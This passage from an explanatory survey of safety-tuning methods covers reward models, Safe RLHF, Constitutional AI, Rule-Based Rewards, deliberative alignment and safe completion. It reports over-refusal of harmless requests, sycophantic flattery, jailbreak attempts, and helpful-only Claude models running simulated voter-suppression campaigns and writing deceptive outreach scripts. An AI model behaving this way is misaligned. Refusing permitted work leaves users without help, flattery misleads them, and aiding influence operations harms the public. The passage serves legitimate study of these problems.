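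Bai and colleagues then trained reward models mainly on one kind of judgment and tested them on the other, and the models did much worse than chance. A reward model that had learned nothing relevant would pick the right answer about half the time, so these models had learned to prefer the wrong one. This is probably because, when someone asks for help with a crime, the more helpful answer is usually the more harmful one. A reward model trained only on helpfulness will score that answer higher, and tuning will then favor it.

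The language models behaved as this would predict. Those tuned only on helpfulness data were far easier to red-team, while those tuned on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were very helpful and much less harmful. This is stronger evidence about tuning than the InstructGPT results, because the two groups of models differed mainly in whether their data included harmlessness judgments. It also shows that a developer can unintentionally make a model more permissive by tuning it to be useful.

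### Varying the amount of safety data

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) at Meta trained six versions of the same model with different amounts of safety data. Each version used the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. They scored each version's answers with one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness.

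As the share of safety data grew, safety scores on risky prompts rose sharply and very low scores became rarer. The average helpfulness score stayed level, which the researchers attributed to the large amount of helpfulness data already in the mix. The steady rise in safety scores is good evidence that the added safety data caused the improvement, because an accident in one training run would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

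Although the average stayed level, the model refused more harmless requests as safety data was added. Touvron and colleagues counted these over-refusals with a classifier trained to detect refusals. On ordinary prompts, the rate rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight. It rose from 15% to 27% on 210 borderline prompts they had written to sound dangerous but be harmless, such as a request for the recipe for a sweet called Christmas crack. So besides teaching the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the additional safety data made it more inclined to refuse requests that merely sound dangerous.

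A weakness of the experiment is that its safety scores came from Meta's own reward models, which were trained on the company's judgments about what is safe. If those judgments left out some type of harm, the scores would probably miss it too.

In its full training runs, Meta combined two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. It used the safety score if the prompt came from the safety collection or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. This prevents a high helpfulness score from offsetting a very low safety score, but someone has to choose the fixed cutoff.

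### Harm as a limit

Raters who give a single overall judgment have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves, and the judgment does not show how they did so. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SAFERLHF*, give the example of a user who asks how to get the most effective poisons, where one answer begins to explain and the other declines. A rater who is asked which answer is better overall chooses the refusal, but when asked about helpfulness and safety separately, says that the explanation is more helpful and the refusal is safer. A reward model trained only on the overall judgment might learn that refusals are good in general.

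Safe RLHF, a method from Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) at Peking University, keeps the two judgments apart throughout training. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for the procedure described above.) A reward model R learns from the helpfulness judgments, and a second network, the cost model C, learns from the harm judgments. The goal is then to be as helpful as possible without exceeding a limit on harm:

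maximize E[R(x,y)] subject to E[C(x,y)] ≤ 0

For this to work, a cost of zero has to mean something, which comparisons alone cannot ensure. The raters therefore also label each answer as harmful (s = +1) or harmless (s = −1), and the training loss for the cost model has extra terms for these labels:

L = −E[log σ(C(x,y_w) − C(x,y_l)) + log σ(s_w · C(x,y_w)) + log σ(s_l · C(x,y_l))]

Here y_w is the more harmful answer of the pair. The first term ranks the two answers, as in an ordinary reward model. The other two terms push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. A harmful answer adds about 0.13 to the loss through its label if its cost is 2, and about 2.13 if its cost is −2. Ji and colleagues compared the resulting costs with people's safety grades and found that zero fell between the grades people considered unsafe and those they considered safe.

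To enforce the limit, training subtracts the cost from the reward after multiplying it by a number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

maximize E[R(x,y)] − λ · E[C(x,y)], with λ ≥ 0

During training, the multiplier λ rises when the model's average cost is above zero, which increases the penalty for harm. It falls when the average is below zero, which gives helpfulness more weight.

Suppose the explanation about poisons has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while the refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2. At λ = 0.5 the explanation scores 3 − 1 = 2 and the refusal scores 0 + 1 = 1, so training favors the explanation. If the model's answers then exceed the harm limit, λ goes up, and once it passes 0.75 training favors the refusal. If another user asks how to bake bread, a full answer has a reward of 3 and a refusal has a reward of 0, but both have a cost of −2. The penalty term is the same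 for both, so the full answer scores higher however large λ becomes. The method can therefore, in principle, become stricter about harm without encouraging refusals of harmless requests, but in practice this depends on whether the cost model correctly scores answers to harmless requests that look dangerous.

Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and repeated the procedure three times. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from about 53% to about 2.5%. Some harmful answers remained partly because the limit applies to the average cost. Nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which satisfies the limit even though one answer is very harmful. A developer can set a stricter limit, but this makes the model somewhat less helpful.

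Ji and colleagues built a larger dataset for the same method. It has 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, labeled with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. They also collected 166,800 preference judgments, both single and separate. They tuned three small Llama models both with ordinary preference tuning on the single judgments and with Safe RLHF on the separate ones. The table shows how often each tuned model beat its untuned version.

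| Starting model | Helpfulness, single judgments | Helpfulness, separate judgments | Harmlessness, single judgments | Harmlessness, separate judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate judgments gave better results in all six comparisons, though for Alpaca1 the gain in harmlessness was tiny. The judgments and the training method changed together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. A win rate also doesn't measure how often answers are harmful, because an answer can be safer than the one it is compared with and still break the policy.

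The data made a larger difference than the method. When Ji and colleagues used Safe RLHF with BeaverTails, an earlier dataset that also has separate judgments, the tuned Alpaca2 beat its untuned version on harmlessness 63.8% of the time, compared with 94.0% with the new dataset. The BeaverTails prompts all came from the internet and probably included few examples of some kinds of harm. For the new dataset, language models wrote most of the prompts for each category and severity level of harm, and people and AI shared the labeling. Better coverage and more consistent labels are both plausible reasons for the improvement. The new dataset is mostly in English, and the researchers say that fields such as medicine and law need additional labels.

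### Claude Mythos 5 with and without harmlessness training

Developers still compare models in this way, though usually for another purpose. Anthropic makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, with reduced harmlessness training, to find out what the models can do when they don't refuse. In June 2026, it published results for a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time (Anthropic, 2026).

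In one test, Anthropic told the model to run a campaign of fake accounts to discourage people from voting for a particular candidate. The model worked on simulated social media platforms with moderators and other obstacles. Anthropic ran the scenario nine times and scored the model on 70 criteria, such as whether each account posted at realistic hours for its claimed location. The helpful-only version met 67.1% of the criteria. In a second scenario, where the task was to inflame divisions between groups within a country, it met 46.8%. The fully trained version refused both tasks "essentially from the first turn".

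This fits the first two claims of the tuning diagnosis well. The model was able to run much of such a campaign, and harmlessness training largely determined whether it would. The comparison is less precise than Meta's as an experiment on tuning, because Anthropic does not describe how the two versions' training differed and gives no refusal rate for the fully trained version.

Later models showed the same contrast. In July, Anthropic reported that the fully trained Claude Opus 5 continued to refuse. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that the helpful-only version had a median score of 29.5 on a new 32-point scale in the voter-suppression scenario, up from 24.0 for Mythos 5. The fully trained version again refused. Anthropic cautions that the campaigns targeted simulated users, so the scores do not show how well they would work on real people. Still,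 a failure to refuse could do more damage as the underlying model becomes more capable.

### Requests unlike the test set

The voter-suppression task is relatively easy to refuse because its purpose is explicit. The same fully trained Mythos 5 did less well on other requests when Anthropic tested it without additional safeguards. It refused 90.25% of malicious requests in a coding tool, in a test whose 61 prompts included requests for malware. It refused 85.71% of 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer. For example, it sometimes agreed to compile information about individuals.

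In a test conversation about elections, Mythos 5 was asked for voter outreach scripts that would seem to come from members of the local community. It had refused a similar task, but this time it noted in its reasoning that the scripts could be deceptive and then wrote them. Instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service reduced the problem. Anthropic had found a similar weakness in earlier models when it simulated longer conversations that followed the tactics of an influence operation step by step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in 90% of these conversations and Claude Opus 4.7 in 94%, although both had handled nearly all of the single election requests correctly.

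A training experiment measures the average effect of tuning on the prompts in its test. It is good evidence that tuning caused the change on those prompts and similar ones, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of requests. Even though OpenAI split its prompts by customer, both groups came from the same source. Over 96% of its training data was in English, and most of its early customers came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees' contacts.

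The effects of tuning can carry over to new kinds of request. InstructGPT followed instructions in French and answered questions about computer code, although its tuning data contained very little of either. But when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain to leave its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that too few of the training prompts contained false assumptions. They found no general rule for which behaviors would carry over, and it would be risky to assume that refusals carry over as readily as instruction-following does.

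### What raters reward

Even on familiar requests, the quality of the preferences limits how well preference tuning can work. Raters usually see a prompt and a few answers, but not who wrote the prompt or what happened next. OpenAI's contractors could not see the setting in which customers would use an answer. A hurried rater may mistake the rope message for an ordinary shopping question.

A small majority of raters is enough to do damage, because tuning can nearly eliminate the reply that the minority prefers. Suppose six out of ten raters prefer the reply that lists shops, and the model initially gives this reply half the time. The learned reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favor of the list. With perfect training, the model would list shops 69% of the time at β = 0.5 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1.

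Training on human preferences can also reward flattery, because people often like to hear that they are right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed Anthropic's published helpfulness comparisons and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. They also found that people sometimes chose a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake over a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Flattery is also a safety problem when the model endorses a delusion or a plan for self-harm.

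The developer's instructions influence raters too. InstructGPT tended to hedge, even on simple questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect they caused this by telling contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty.

Hiring more raters would reduce random mistakes and could reveal where raters disagree, but it would not remove a preference that most of them share. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most of its comparisons, so the data usually did not show whether a choice was obvious or contested. Ouyang and colleagues also point out that averaging may be the wrong way to settle some disagreements. They suggest that if a text mainly affects a minority group, the judgments of raters from that group might deserve more weight.

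## Experiments that train models on written rules

In preference tuning, a model learns a developer's policy only through the choices of raters, who may disagree or read their instructions differently. The policy may also change after they finish. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI. Some raters who ranked replies to messages about self-harm favored replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help a user in another country. To correct a preference like this, a developer often has to relabel old answers or collect new ones, which is slow and expensive.

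Mu and colleagues trained a model on human safety judgments and found that it refused every harmless request in their test. They had asked raters for varied answers to each prompt, but had not specified how many harmless prompts should come with a refusal marked as bad, and only a third did. The reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and it scored refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as real help, even though the safety judgments made up only 1% of its data. The researchers discovered the problem only after a full training run, and fixed it by adding stock refusals, marked as bad, to the answers for harmless prompts.

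Since 2022, Anthropic and OpenAI have looked for ways to train models more directly on the written policy. Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI first, and OpenAI followed with Rule-Based Rewards, deliberative alignment and, in August 2025, safe completion.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful messages. The resulting assistant often gave replies such as "I can't answer that" to sensitive questions, and could keep doing so for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic kept human judgments of helpfulness but replaced human judgments of harm with those of a language model applying 16 written principles.

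Anthropic began with a model it had tuned only to be helpful. When the researchers requested help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, the model's answer named an app that could do it. They then prompted the model to identify what was harmful in that answer, and its critique said that hacking into someone's wifi is an invasion of privacy. Finally, they prompted it to rewrite the answer without the harmful parts, and the new answer advised against the hacking. The researchers ran this critique and revision four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, using a randomly chosen principle each time. Anthropic then fine-tuned a base model on the revised answers and on helpful answers to ordinary requests.

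In the next stage, the fine-tuned model gave two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model compared them using one of the principles, such as a request to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The probabilities it gave to the two answers became the label, so the label recorded how close the choice was. A reward model learned from about 183,000 of these AI-made comparisons and 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, and reinforcement learning then followed as in ordinary preference tuning.

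Crowdworkers tested the results by talking to pairs of models with 52 billion parameters and choosing the better answer at each turn. They found the constitutional model less harmful and not much less helpful than one trained on human judgments of both helpfulness and harm. It was also almost never evasive. However, the test favored the new model, because Anthropic had told these crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The workers who produced the older model's training data had received no such instruction. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better policy, which human raters could also have applied.

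The experiment also gave some idea of which parts of the method mattered. The first revision removed most of the harmful content. The critiques were often inaccurate, and large models did almost as well when they revised their answers without critiques. Using more principles did not improve the harmlessness scores.

With too much training, the model became harsh with users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to red-team prompts. Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, but the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

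### Rule-Based Rewards

When the principle is to choose the less harmful answer, the grading model determines what counts as harm. Mu and colleagues wanted closer control, so they divided OpenAI's policy into small statements that a model could check one at a time, such as "the response contains a short apology" and "the response contains judgmental language". They first sorted requests into those to refuse briefly, those to decline with sympathy (such as requests for self-harm methods), and those to answer.

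A grading model reads each answer and estimates the probability that each statement is true of it. The system multiplies these probabilities by weights and adds them to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

r_total(x,y) = r_helpful(x,y) + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ(x,y)

Here φᵢ(x,y) is the probability that statement *i* is true of answer *y* to request *x*, and wᵢ is the weight of that statement. Some inputs also combine several statements into an overall class, such as "ideal".

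To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the forbidden content. The policy determined their ranking. The researchers then chose the weights that minimized the average of

max(0, 1 + r_total(worse answer) − r_total(better answer))

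This loss is zero when every better answer scores at least 1 higher than every worse one. Suppose the helpfulness model scores bomb instructions at 3, and a polite refusal and a scolding refusal at 1 each. With a weight of −4 for supplying the content and −1 for judgmental language, the totals become −1 for the instructions, 1 for the polite refusal and 0 for the scolding one. The answers are now in the correct order and 1 apart, so the loss is zero.

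Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People labeled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the grading model's instructions. If the policy changes, the developer can edit the statements and fit the weights again, but still has to repeat the reinforcement learning.

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. Team members graded the answers without knowing which version produced them.

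| Training | Answers free of unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness data and human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness data and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based version had the best F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the other two figures, but the version with human safety data was the safest. An automated test on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations showed a similar pattern, with the human-data version avoiding unsafe content in 99.8% of answers and the rule-based version in 96.0%. The rules therefore reduced over-refusal but led to some additional permissive output.

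The method also depends on a capable grading model. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%. Models trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests.

### Deliberative alignment

In Constitutional AI and Rule-Based Rewards, developers use written rules to produce labels or scores. They do not train the model on the text of the rules, so the model has to infer them from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the text itself to reasoning models such as o1, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

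OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then put the relevant part of its safety policy in the system prompt and had a model answer safety-related requests, so the chains of thought referred to the policy. A second model, also given the policy, filtered out poor examples. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining requests, chains of thought and answers, so the model had to learn to recall the rules. Finally, OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a reward model with access to the policy scored its answers.

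In one of OpenAI's examples, a user encodes a request for help evading the police and tells the model not to print the decoded message. o1 decodes the message and works through the policy on illegal behavior in its chain of thought, then refuses. A model that must answer immediately can't do this reasoning first.

OpenAI found that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and also refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 differed from the other models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison cannot show how much the method contributed. In a small outside test, *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024), o1-preview avoided unsafe content on 17 of 20 harmful prompts, compared with 13 for GPT-4o. It also refused two of 20 harmless prompts, whereas GPT-4o refused none, a difference that could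 easily be chance.

*Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, in Scott Alexander's newsletter Astral Codex Ten, summed up the method as Constitutional AI plus chain of thought. Mowshowitz, in *On deliberative alignment*, thought it an excellent way to stop a model from making mistakes within a fixed set of written rules. But he argued that if the model's aims already differ from what people intend, the method only helps it do the wrong thing and may well make the problem much worse. He also pointed out that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were designed for models that did not reason about policy, so attackers might find new ones aimed at the chain of thought.

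Other researchers soon adapted the procedure. *STAR-1* (2025) wrote policies for eight categories of harm and gave them to the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, along with 41,000 requests, to produce a much smaller set of training examples. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes the unsafe behavior that persists after such training to the base model. This is plausible if tuning mainly changes the probabilities of answers the model could already give. OpenAI kept the first stage of the method but changed what it rewarded.

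### A dual-use question under refusal training

A dual-use request could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, OpenAI argues that refusal training handles these requests badly because it teaches a model to comply fully with requests it classifies as safe and refuse the rest outright.

In OpenAI's main example, which is about igniting fireworks, a user requests the electrical specifications needed to set off a small charge from a distance. OpenAI tested two versions of the request on o3, a reasoning model it had trained to refuse. When the wording resembled an engineering exercise, o3 supplied the calculations and a list of recommended parts. When the user asked how to light the charge from a distance, o3 reasoned that the request concerned weapons and refused, although both versions asked for the same information.

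During refusal training, a developer has to label such a request as one to answer or one to refuse. Labeling it "answer" trains the model to give the full specifications, even though some people who ask may want to build a bomb. Labeling it "refuse" trains the model to turn away display organizers and students as well. More examples may make the model more consistent across wordings, but they cannot make either label right for everyone who asks.

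OpenAI's earlier rules on illegal activity contributed to the problem because they required the model to refuse any request that sought, or came close to seeking, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The test in the revised rules is whether the answer would provide "meaningful facilitation", meaning it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model may now give a broad overview of common methods of car theft, for example, but not a usable procedure.

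### The safe-completion reward

Like deliberative alignment, safe-completion training starts with a policy that OpenAI shows to a model and later removes from the training examples. But OpenAI gives different instructions with the policy, telling the model to choose among a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

In reinforcement learning, two reward models then score each answer *i* from 0 to 1. One gives a safety score sᵢ, which is 1 for an answer that fully follows the policy, 0 for a severe violation and somewhere in between for a minor one. The other gives a helpfulness score hᵢ, which can be high for either of two reasons. The answer may do what the user asked, or it may serve the user's wider interests by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. The final reward is the product:

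rᵢ = hᵢ · sᵢ

The following table applies this to the firework question, with invented scores.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A few usable figures | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| No figures, but safety standards and other sources of help | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Training would favor the last answer, which resembles GPT-5's. GPT-5 declined to provide figures, referred the user to fire-safety standards, the manufacturer's documentation and certified equipment, and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier. For a question about the history of fireworks, a full answer would score close to 1 on both measures, so training would favor it.

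Rule-Based Rewards adds the safety and helpfulness scores, so a very high helpfulness score could in principle outweigh a penalty for unsafe content. If the scores are multiplied instead, a safety score of zero makes the total zero, however helpful the answer is. Multiplication also applies to each answer separately, whereas Safe RLHF limits only the average harm.

The limit is weaker for minor violations. An answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.8 would earn 0.72, more than the fully compliant answer in the table, because its helpfulness is 1.5 times as high while its safety is divided by only 1.25. In general, a riskier answer earns more whenever its helpfulness rises by a larger factor than its safety falls. How much permissive output this allows depends on how severely the safety model marks borderline answers, which OpenAI decides through its policy.

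### What OpenAI found

OpenAI compared safe completion with refusal training in two ways. In a controlled experiment, it trained two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in the type of safety training. It also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. This comparison is closer to real use, but the models also differed in design, training data and general ability.

The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT conversations, and each model answered every prompt four times. Two-thirds of the prompts were about illegal activity. A reasoning model graded the answers and sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious.

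In the controlled experiment, safe completion made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on other prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal activity. OpenAI thinks the additional failures were probably minor. The differences between the released models were larger. GPT-5 Thinking's safety rate was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Safety on malicious prompts did not generally improve in the controlled experiment, so GPT-5 Thinking's gain on them may be due more to other changes in the model.

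OpenAI measured helpfulness only for safe answers, on a scale from 1 to 4. In the controlled experiment, helpfulness rose slightly for benign and dual-use prompts but by more than a point for malicious ones. The scale explains part of this difference. A bare refusal scores 1, while a refusal with safety advice scores 2, even if the user gets nothing they asked for. Training models to add such advice therefore raises the score almost automatically.

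Unsafe answers from safe-completion models tended to be less dangerous than those from the other models. OpenAI checked this separately with 620 prompts about biological risks. Of o3's unsafe answers, 42.7% could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled experiment on the same prompts, the two methods were equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

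OpenAI also asked people to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behavior. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without knowing which model wrote which answer.

| Judgment | Refusal training, controlled | Safe completion, controlled | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Answer is the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

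Answers that reviewers rated as clearly unsafe, the worst of four grades, fell by a third in the controlled experiment and by half between the released models. The reviewers had not seen OpenAI's policy, so their agreement with the automated grader is good evidence that the answers became safer by standards other than the company's own. They still rated about one in ten of the new models' answers unsafe or borderline unsafe.

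### An outside test of safe completion

An independent test from July 2026 suggests that one part of the approach is weaker than it looks. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. They tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers.

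On dual-use prompts, general answers that stayed on the risky topic were unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 52% for direct answers. General answers can still reveal how something works or where it is vulnerable. When a model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that, its answers were unsafe only 19% of the time. In the firework example, a supplier checklist would be concrete help with a safer task, whereas a general description of how firing circuits work would stay on the risky topic.

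Small changes in wording also affected whether answers were safe. Among sets of paraphrased dual-use requests, 53% got only safe answers, 21% got only unsafe answers, and 25% got a mixture. Safe completion was supposed to reduce this dependence on wording, but most of the 20 models came from other developers, which may have used different methods.

GPT-5.4 had the highest average score for answers that were both safe and helpful, 0.56 out of 1. Uppaal and colleagues showed it the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of answer would be appropriate. It often recommended a limited answer or a refusal. In these cases, the model could identify the right response when asked but did not produce it in ordinary use, so teaching it the policy again might achieve little.

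The exact percentages are uncertain. For dual-use answers, the automated grader's harm scores differed from the average human score by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, more than individual people's scores differed from one another.

Researchers have since extended the multiplied reward to agents that operate computers. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), an agent earns credit for a legitimate task only if it finishes the task without triggering a hazard at any step. Giving up without accomplishing any of the task also earns zero reward. Openly harmful tasks have no legitimate way to succeed, so the researchers handle them separately by training the agent on examples of refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) also keeps refusals for harmful requests but makes them more explanatory and constructive.

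### Repetitive safety data and over-refusal

Over-refusal has persisted through these changes in method. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that existing remedies reduce it only partly. It proposes rewarding a model's reasoning and final answer separately, so the model can reason through a risky request instead of stopping at the first sign of danger.

Safety training data may be part of the reason models refuse harmless requests. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the answers in three public safety datasets were highly repetitive, with many variations on "I'm sorry, but", while the prompts were far more varied. Between 5% and 15% of the two-token sequences in the answers were distinct, depending on the dataset, compared with about 21% in general training data. Liu and colleagues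 argue that a model trained on such data memorizes the refusal phrases and uses them too readily. In one of their examples, a small Llama model refuses to help a student who wants to "smash" an exam.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on sets of 100,000 examples, varying the share of safety data. They then measured refusals on XSTest, a public test that includes harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words.

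| Share of safety data | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 40% | 84% |
| 70% | 81% |
| 100% | 97% |

The upward trend agrees with Meta's Llama 2 experiment, in which more safety data also led to more refusals of borderline prompts. But this model refused 63% of the harmless prompts without any safety data, so most of its false refusals must have had another cause. This experiment also changed the amount of safety data but not its variety. To show that repetition causes false refusals, the researchers would need to compare equal amounts of repetitive and varied refusals.

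The study's remedy for over-refusal leaves the data unchanged and adds a term to the training loss that affects how the model's internal signals vary. The share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered rose from 51% to 86%, and its scores on four safety tests also improved. It is unclear why this worked, because the study's abstract describes the term as a penalty on concentrated variation, while the printed formula rewards concentration. Still, the result suggests that a developer can reduce over-refusal without accepting more harmful answers.

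### How much over-refusal a developer accepts

When a developer cannot reduce both errors at once, it has to decide how many needless refusals it will accept to prevent one harmful answer. Let *p* be the probability that answering a certain request would cause harm, H the cost of that harm, and R the cost of refusing someone with a harmless purpose. Answering has an expected cost of p · H, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) · R. Refusal is the better choice when

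p > R / (R + H)

If a harmful answer is 9 times as bad as a needless refusal, the model should refuse once the probability of harm exceeds 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. The developer chooses to have the model answer every request below the threshold, including a few that will lead to harm. A developer who tolerates fewer needless refusals has to set a higher threshold and accept more harmful answers.

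The right threshold varies by subject. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of over-refusal in models that handle images, argues that models should answer sensitive but legitimate medical questions and be much more cautious about serious crime.

In the results for Rule-Based Rewards, which model looks best depends on how bad a developer considers unsafe answers relative to over-refusals. Mu and colleagues' rule-based model had 2.7 percentage points more unsafe answers than the model trained with human safety data, but 12.3 points fewer over-refusals. The rule-based model had the higher F1 score, which treats the two errors as equally important. A developer that considers a point of unsafe answers more than about 4.5 times as bad as a point of over-refusals should prefer the human-data model.

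Safe completion changes this calculation. If offering a useful alternative makes turning away a harmless user half as bad, and harm is still 9 times as bad as a bare refusal, the threshold for withholding risky details falls from 10% to about 5%. The developer can then withhold those details from more people. This works only if the alternative is safe, and in Uppaal and colleagues' test almost a fifth of the answers that redirected a request were unsafe.

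## Studies of what tuning changes inside the model

When a tuned model refuses a request it would once have answered, tuning may have erased the harmful knowledge or only changed when the model uses it. Comparing answers before and after tuning cannot show which happened, because either change produces the same refusal. The difference matters to developers who rely on tuning, because knowledge that remains can surface in conversations the tuning did not cover. Researchers have therefore examined the numbers inside models, mostly small ones whose weights anyone can download.

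### Activations, directions and probes

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. These numbers, called activations, vary with the input. The weights, which determine what each layer adds, stay fixed unless someone trains the model further.

A list of 1,024 activations can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions. Researchers often find that a property of a text, such as its toxicity, corresponds to a direction in this space, so that the further the point lies along that direction, the more toxic the text.

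To find such a direction, they can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations instead of words. They run labeled examples through the model, record the activations h, and fit a list of numbers w and a single number b so that this formula predicts the labels:

P(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

The product w · h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by the matching number in w, and σ is the logistic function, as in the Bradley–Terry model. For example, with two activations, w = (2, −1) and b = 0, the point (3, 1) has a score of 5, which gives a 99% probability of harm, and the point (1, 3) has a score of −1, which gives 27%.

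An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use that information when it writes its answer.

### Toxic components after tuning

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for what DPO changes inside GPT-2 medium, a small base model with 24 layers, when it makes the model less toxic. They first trained a probe on a collection of about 560,000 online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, and it correctly classified 94% of the comments they had held back.

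The researchers then searched the weights for components that point in the same direction as the probe. Each layer of this model has 4,096 small components. When the incoming activations match a component's trigger, it adds a fixed list of numbers to them, which makes certain words more likely. The components closest to the probe's direction promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting the contribution of one of them lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to draw out extremely toxic text. This is better evidence than the probe alone because it shows that the component's direction affects the output.

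The researchers tuned the model on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one toxic. DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but barely changed the weights. The toxic components were practically unchanged but less active, because many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the activations away from what triggers these components. When the researchers made a few of them easier to trigger, the score returned to 0.458, about where it had started, and the model's general ability to predict text did not suffer, so tuning had bypassed this model's capacity for toxic text without removing it.

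Lee and colleagues suspect the changes were so small because the KL penalty rewards a model for staying close to its starting point, but they did not test this. The penalty applies to the model's outputs rather than its weights, so it could favor small weight changes only indirectly.

### How safety tuning separates requests

GPT-2 medium only continues text, and a swear word is fairly easy to recognize wherever it occurs. Harm is more difficult for a chat model to recognize, because the harm in a request often comes from a combination of words. For example, a request to design a bomb is dangerous, but a request to design a bicycle or explain the history of bombs is not.

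Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built an artificial language in which some tokens stood for tasks and others for the subjects of those tasks. They labeled some pairings unsafe, trained small models from scratch on this language, then tuned them to return an empty answer to unsafe pairings. They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a form of unlearning that trains the model toward the preferred answer and away from the unwanted one. Where possible, they repeated their measurements on real models by comparing Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions.

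To see whether tuning had separated safe from unsafe inputs, they calculated the average activations of each group, μ_safe and μ_unsafe, and measured how far each new input h lay from the two averages:

τ = ‖h − μ_unsafe‖ − ‖h − μ_safe‖

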